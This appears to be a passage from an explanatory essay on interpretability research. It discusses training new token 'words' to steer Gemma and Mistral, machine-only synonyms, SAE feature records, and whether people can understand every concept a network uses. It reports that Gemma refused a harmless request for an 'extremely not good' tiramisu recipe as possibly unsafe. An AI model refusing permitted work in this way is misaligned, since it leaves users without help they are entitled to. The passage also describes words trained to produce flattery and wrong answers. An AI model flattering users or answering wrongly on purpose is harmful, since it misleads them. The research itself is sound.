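$$\min_{e_w}\; \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \sigma\big(\beta (r_c - r_r)\big) - \log \sigma(\beta r_c)\right],$$

where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ and $\beta$ is a constant. The first term falls when the chosen response gains more than the rejected one. On its own, it would also reward an embedding that made both responses less likely, as long as the rejected one lost more. The second term discourages this.

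The first experiment in the 2025 position paper tested response length. Gemma never complied when asked to "ensure" that a response had 400 to 600 words, or 600 to 1,000. The researchers replaced "ensure" with a new token and trained it on pairs of responses in which only the chosen one had the right length. With this new word, many more responses met the limits. The prompt still stated the limits in English, so the new word mainly made Gemma follow them.

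The second experiment trained a new word to make responses more varied. A stronger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, wrote a series of different responses to each request, and the training favored the next response in the series over a repeat of the previous one. In the test, Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing finds the right number within ten attempts with probability $1 - (8/9)^{10} \approx 69\%$. Without the new word, Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so even after 100 attempts its chance was about 20%. The new word made its guesses much more varied.

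A third word was meant to teach people one of the model's concepts. Gemma wrote several responses to each request and scored them itself, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses became the training pair. The word therefore stands for whatever Gemma rates as good. Gemma scored its responses 3.8 out of 5 on average when the researchers asked for "extremely" good ones in this sense, and 3.2 when they asked for "extremely not" good ones. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely not good, Gemma refused, saying the recipe might be unsafe. Refusals were often among its lowest-scoring responses, so this refusal reflected its own standards.

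### "Lack" as a synonym for brevity

In the follow-up, the researchers asked the model what the new words meant. Using a small version of Gemma 3, they trained one word on single-sentence answers and then asked for ten synonyms. Gemma falsely replied that the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", and its synonyms included "no", "lack", "absence" and "void".

Hewitt and colleagues tested "lack", which seemed the strangest synonym for the new word Gemma had been trained on. They added "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions, without the new word. The average length of Gemma's answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Its tiramisu recipe was "Okay. Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." Another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had never been given the new word, but its median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms because they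 look unrelated to people but have a similar effect on models.

They tested other synonyms the same way, which they call plug-in evaluation. The score is the share of the gap between the model's usual behavior and the training data that a word closes:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{x - \text{usual}}{\text{training data} - \text{usual}}.$$

For example, the training answers averaged 1.2 sentences, and asking for a "statement" answer gave 7.0. "Statement" therefore closed $(42.9 - 7.0)/(42.9 - 1.2) = 86\%$ of the gap. By the same calculation, "lack" closed 65%.

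The researchers also had Gemma answer twelve questions about each new word. Gemini turned the answers into an instruction of several sentences, and the researchers tested this instruction in place of the word.

| Goal of the new word | New word | Longer instruction | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
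| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

Most of the longer instructions worked well, so a model can often put what it learned from a new word into usable English. Single synonyms were much less reliable. For the word that makes Gemma say "like" often, Gemma gave the synonyms "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone", and none closed more than 5% of the gap. The researchers had started this word's embedding as a copy of the embedding for "single", so Gemma was probably describing that starting point rather than what training had added.

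A high score doesn't show that a description is accurate, either. The training data for wrong answers contained factual errors, but the longer instruction to Gemma was to reply with a random word or a string of characters, or to refuse. The instruction scored 127% because such replies are even more wrong than factual errors. "Lack" is more convincing, since it had a large effect on two models. But it may not be a synonym for machines only, because a person told to give "a lack answer" might also guess that something should be left out. The same test with people, and with random nouns in place of "lack", would show how unusual the effect is.

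### Words for goals that people had chosen

None of these experiments named a concept found without supervision. Each concept had an English description before it had a new word. To produce the training data for flattery, for example, Hewitt and colleagues told a language model to flatter the user "as much as possible", and the instructions for the other six goals were just as plain. The experiments show that a single embedding can carry a meaning and that a model can partly report it, but they don't address human-vocabulary bias.

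For concepts that people can describe, a new word may also have little advantage over a description. In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) trained a new word in the model Mistral 7B to produce answers under 50 words. The word closed 95.5% of the gap, compared with 94.8% for the English instruction that had produced the training data. For answers suited to children, the new word closed 69.2% and the instruction 85.7%. When asked to explain this second word, Mistral sometimes produced made-up words, such as "Poornessily". Park and colleagues suspect that these were failed attempts to write the new word, which Mistral got wrong because it had never seen the word in a response, so they may not be names for machine concepts.

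Later work has the same limitation. *Concept Tokens* (2026) trains a new token on the Wikipedia article about the Eiffel Tower, with the token replacing the tower's name. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) trains a token to stand for a trait that worries researchers.

Two of Hewitt and colleagues' words come closer to a machine concept. People decided that the third word in the position paper should mean "good", but Gemma's own scores determined what counted as good. In the follow-up, one word stands for responses to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than a reference response. Using the word worked in 67% of cases, compared with 28% for giving Gemma five examples. Most readers would struggle to tell which of two responses Gemini assigns a higher probability, so a word can evidently be trained on a standard that only a model can apply.

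A feature's activity is also such a standard. To train a word for an unnamed feature, researchers could have the model write several responses to each request, run an SAE on them, and choose the response in which the feature is most active over the one in which it is least active. This raises some problems that the published experiments didn't have to solve:

- **Other differences.** If the feature is more active in longer responses, the word may come to mean "long". The two responses in a pair should have similar lengths and topics, and some pairs should differ in the target feature but not in its closest neighbors.
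- **Features of a single dictionary.** The word should also activate the matching feature in SAEs with other seeds. Otherwise it may only name an accident of one training run.
- **Features that don't show in responses.** A request for a certain kind of answer suits a feature for tone or content. It doesn't suit one that tracks the distance to the last period or adjusts the model's confidence.

If the plug-in test worked, it could help measure human-vocabulary bias. Suppose the feature's average activity is 0.2 in ordinary responses and 1.2 in the chosen ones. The new word raises it to 1.1, closing 90% of the gap, while the best English description that people and models can write raises it only to 0.5, closing 30%. The 60-percentage-point difference is an estimate of what the description fails to convey to the model. Some of that difference may be due to poor writing, so the estimate would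 be more convincing if many different descriptions had failed.

People would have to learn the word too. A fair test would be to show them examples and check whether they can then tell which new responses fit the word. If they can't, the word is useful for controlling the model but no more informative to readers than a serial number.

The closest existing method is probably *SAEVerbalizer*, which starts from features that an SAE has found. It inserts a feature's direction into a language model's activations and trains the model's later layers to describe the feature. The trained model can also describe features it wasn't trained on, including features from other dictionaries. But the method changes the model's weights, and its descriptions use ordinary words, so it doesn't help with features that ordinary words don't fit.

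### Reporting a feature without a label

Researchers can also skip the name and publish a record of the feature. The entries in this example are made up:

| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| Address | feature 8,214 of a named SAE, layer 12 of a named model |
| Recurrence | found with 9 of 10 other seeds |
| Frequency | active on 0.3% of tokens |
| Examples | five texts from each tenth of its activity range |
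| Neighbors | features 1,902 and 7,730, with texts that activate only one of the three |
| Effects | removing it makes next-token predictions less certain but promotes no particular token |
| Coherence | readers find the intruder in 70% of trials (guessing: 20%) |

A feature's address has to include the SAE, because another training run would number its features differently. The feature's effects need a separate entry because, as Liu and Deng point out, a summary of the activating texts doesn't cover them.

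Examples from a feature's whole activity range matter because the feature can mean different things at different strengths, which the strongest texts alone wouldn't show. Paulo and Belrose tested this with a variation on their intruder test, using five texts that all activated the same feature. Four came from one tenth of its activity range and the fifth from another. If most features only marked whether one concept was present, a model could only guess which text was the odd one out. Llama 3.1 70B found it 51% of the time when the four texts were from the strongest tenth and the fifth was from the weakest. When the four were weak and the fifth was strong, it found it only about 13% of the time, below the 20% expected from guessing. Paulo and Belrose don't explain this asymmetry, but they conclude that most features aren't simple markers of a single concept.

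The coherence entry comes from the standard intruder test, in which the fifth text doesn't activate the feature. Language models can also take this test, which makes it practical for large dictionaries. Across 56 features, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human readers' scores. Paulo and Belrose also calculated each method's ordinary correlation with the human scores, which was 0.84 for Claude on the intruder test, 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.50 for detection. Claude had an advantage because it did the same task as the people, but the results still suggest that relying on a written label loses information about what readers can recognize.

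They tried a cheaper method too, in which a small language model turns each text into a vector. For a new text $q$, one computes

$$\Delta(q) = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{e \in E^+} \cos(q, e) - \sum_{e \in E^-} \cos(q, e)\right),$$

where $E^+$ contains $N$ texts that activate the feature and $E^-$ contains $N$ that don't. A positive value means that $q$ is more similar to the active texts. If the feature is coherent, texts that activate it should have higher values than texts that don't. This worked less well. The correlation with the human scores was only 0.48. The method was also little better than guessing at telling apart texts from different tenths of a feature's activity range. Only comparisons with the strongest tenth did better, with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.70 (guessing: 0.5). One likely reason is that the vectors represent the whole text, while many features depend on a particular token.

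All of these tests still depend on a judgment of similarity. People usually scored higher than Claude on the intruder test, which Paulo and Belrose welcome as a sign that language models aren't seeing convoluted patterns that people can't find. The result is less encouraging for unfamiliar concepts, because a pattern that neither people nor Claude notice will get a low score. The record should therefore list coherence as one entry among several rather than require it for inclusion.

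Records have practical drawbacks. Nobody can search a dictionary for a concept with no words attached, and two researchers will struggle to discuss feature 8,214 without giving it a nickname. Hewitt and colleagues' point about convenience applies here. A nickname with no obvious meaning would do less harm than a label like "sentiment".

### Discovering unknown concepts

Researchers can also use features before anyone has named them. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues recommend SAEs for discovering unknown concepts. They think SAEs are good at producing a list of candidate concepts but often worse than simpler methods when the concept is known in advance, and they use this difference to explain why studies of SAEs have reached such different conclusions.

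The evidence against SAEs comes mainly from two large evaluations. The first tested classifiers on 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used SAE features did no better than those that used the model's activations directly. The second evaluation used 500 concepts. Four simpler methods detected them better than the SAE did, and asking the model to include a concept worked better than amplifying a feature. Peng and colleagues find these results unsurprising because an SAE's reconstruction leaves out some of the information in an activation, and because language models are trained to follow instructions.

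Their first positive example is about news headlines. Researchers led by Movva trained an SAE on vectors representing headlines, picked the features that best predicted how many readers engaged with the headlines, and had a language model label those features. The resulting hypotheses were statistically significant more often than those from other methods, and raters found them more helpful. In the second example, a language model completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Without having to guess in advance that "rabbit" would matter, researchers found that a feature for it was active before the model began the second line. This suggested that the model had planned the rhyme, and interventions supported that interpretation.

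The division between known and unknown concepts fits these studies well, but the usefulness of SAEs for discovering unknown concepts has been tested less often and less systematically, and one of the main examples is the authors' own work. They also mention newer studies in which SAEs do well with known concepts. A better argument for their position is that discovery can succeed even with unreliable features. If a feature leads researchers to suspect that surprise makes people click on headlines, they can mark which headlines express surprise and check the claim without the SAE. A feature that misses half of the surprising headlines can still lead to a correct hypothesis, while a surprise detector with the same flaw would be useless.

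Peng and colleagues call a concept unknown if the researcher couldn't have said beforehand that it was the answer, even if it is familiar once someone names it. They give surprise as an example. They also treat concepts as natural-language descriptions, so each application ends with a sentence that people can read. The headline study selected features by how well they predicted engagement, which doesn't favor features that can be named. But each hypothesis then had the form "headlines that contain this concept receive more engagement", which requires a description of the feature.

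An unnamed feature could still support a finding. Researchers could report that feature 812 predicts engagement on new headlines and publish the feature's record. For features with labels, they could compare how well the feature and the label each predict engagement. If the feature predicts it much better, the label probably leaves out something relevant.

### Whether people can understand every concept

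New words and published records would be of limited use if networks relied on concepts that people could never understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call these alien concepts and distinguish them from concepts that people don't have yet but could learn from a good explanation. A feature that nobody can label might represent either kind of concept, or it might be noise.

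Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that alien concepts play little or no part in how intelligences within some "explanatory complexity class" behave. The strong version holds that people can understand everything important for the behavior of such an intelligence, and the weak version that they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave the term "explanatory complexity class" for others to define and don't settle how to measure "most", though they suggest the share of variance explained as one possibility.

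Ayonrinde and Jaburi say they offer no arguments for the truth of the principle. One of their two reasons for taking it seriously is that interpretability research depends on it, because researchers can't explain a network whose important concepts they can't understand. This is a reason to hope that the principle is true, or to work as if it were, but not evidence that it is true.

The other reason is an analogy with computers. A universal computer can run any program that another computer can, given enough time and memory. The physicist David Deutsch has suggested that people are universal in a similar way when it comes to explanations. If so, a person with enough time, notes and tools could understand any system of the same class. But with enough paper, a person could also run a neural network by hand, doing every multiplication, and get the right answer without learning why it is right.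 Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly say that a complete trace of a network's computation is usually a poor explanation. They require a good explanation to be fairly short, and the analogy gives no reason to expect that a short one always exists.

The principle would follow if all sufficiently capable systems came to share the same concepts. The evidence is mixed, since image and language models agree on broad categories but much less on details. There is better evidence for a modest version of the principle, because the chess grandmasters learned concepts that were new to them. But the researchers had looked specifically for teachable concepts, so the grandmasters' success is weak evidence about the rest.

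The principle also seems hard to refute. It requires only that an explanation exist, not that anyone will find it, so someone who believes it can always say that an unnamed feature has a better explanation no one has found yet. This is one reason Ayonrinde and Jaburi want others to state the conjecture formally and try to prove or refute it.

If the strong version is false but the weak one is true, researchers could still explain most of what a network does, but no improvement in labeling would close the remaining gaps. If the weak version is also false, Ayonrinde and Jaburi think researchers, including those who study networks to make AI safer, should consider changing direction. They warn that people could become "epistemically disempowered", living in a world that runs on knowledge no person understands.

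A new word trained for an alien concept might still change a model's behavior reliably, but nobody using it would know what they were asking for. Researchers could also record when the corresponding feature is active and what happens when they remove it. That might let them notice that a model had started using the feature in a new situation, but not explain why.
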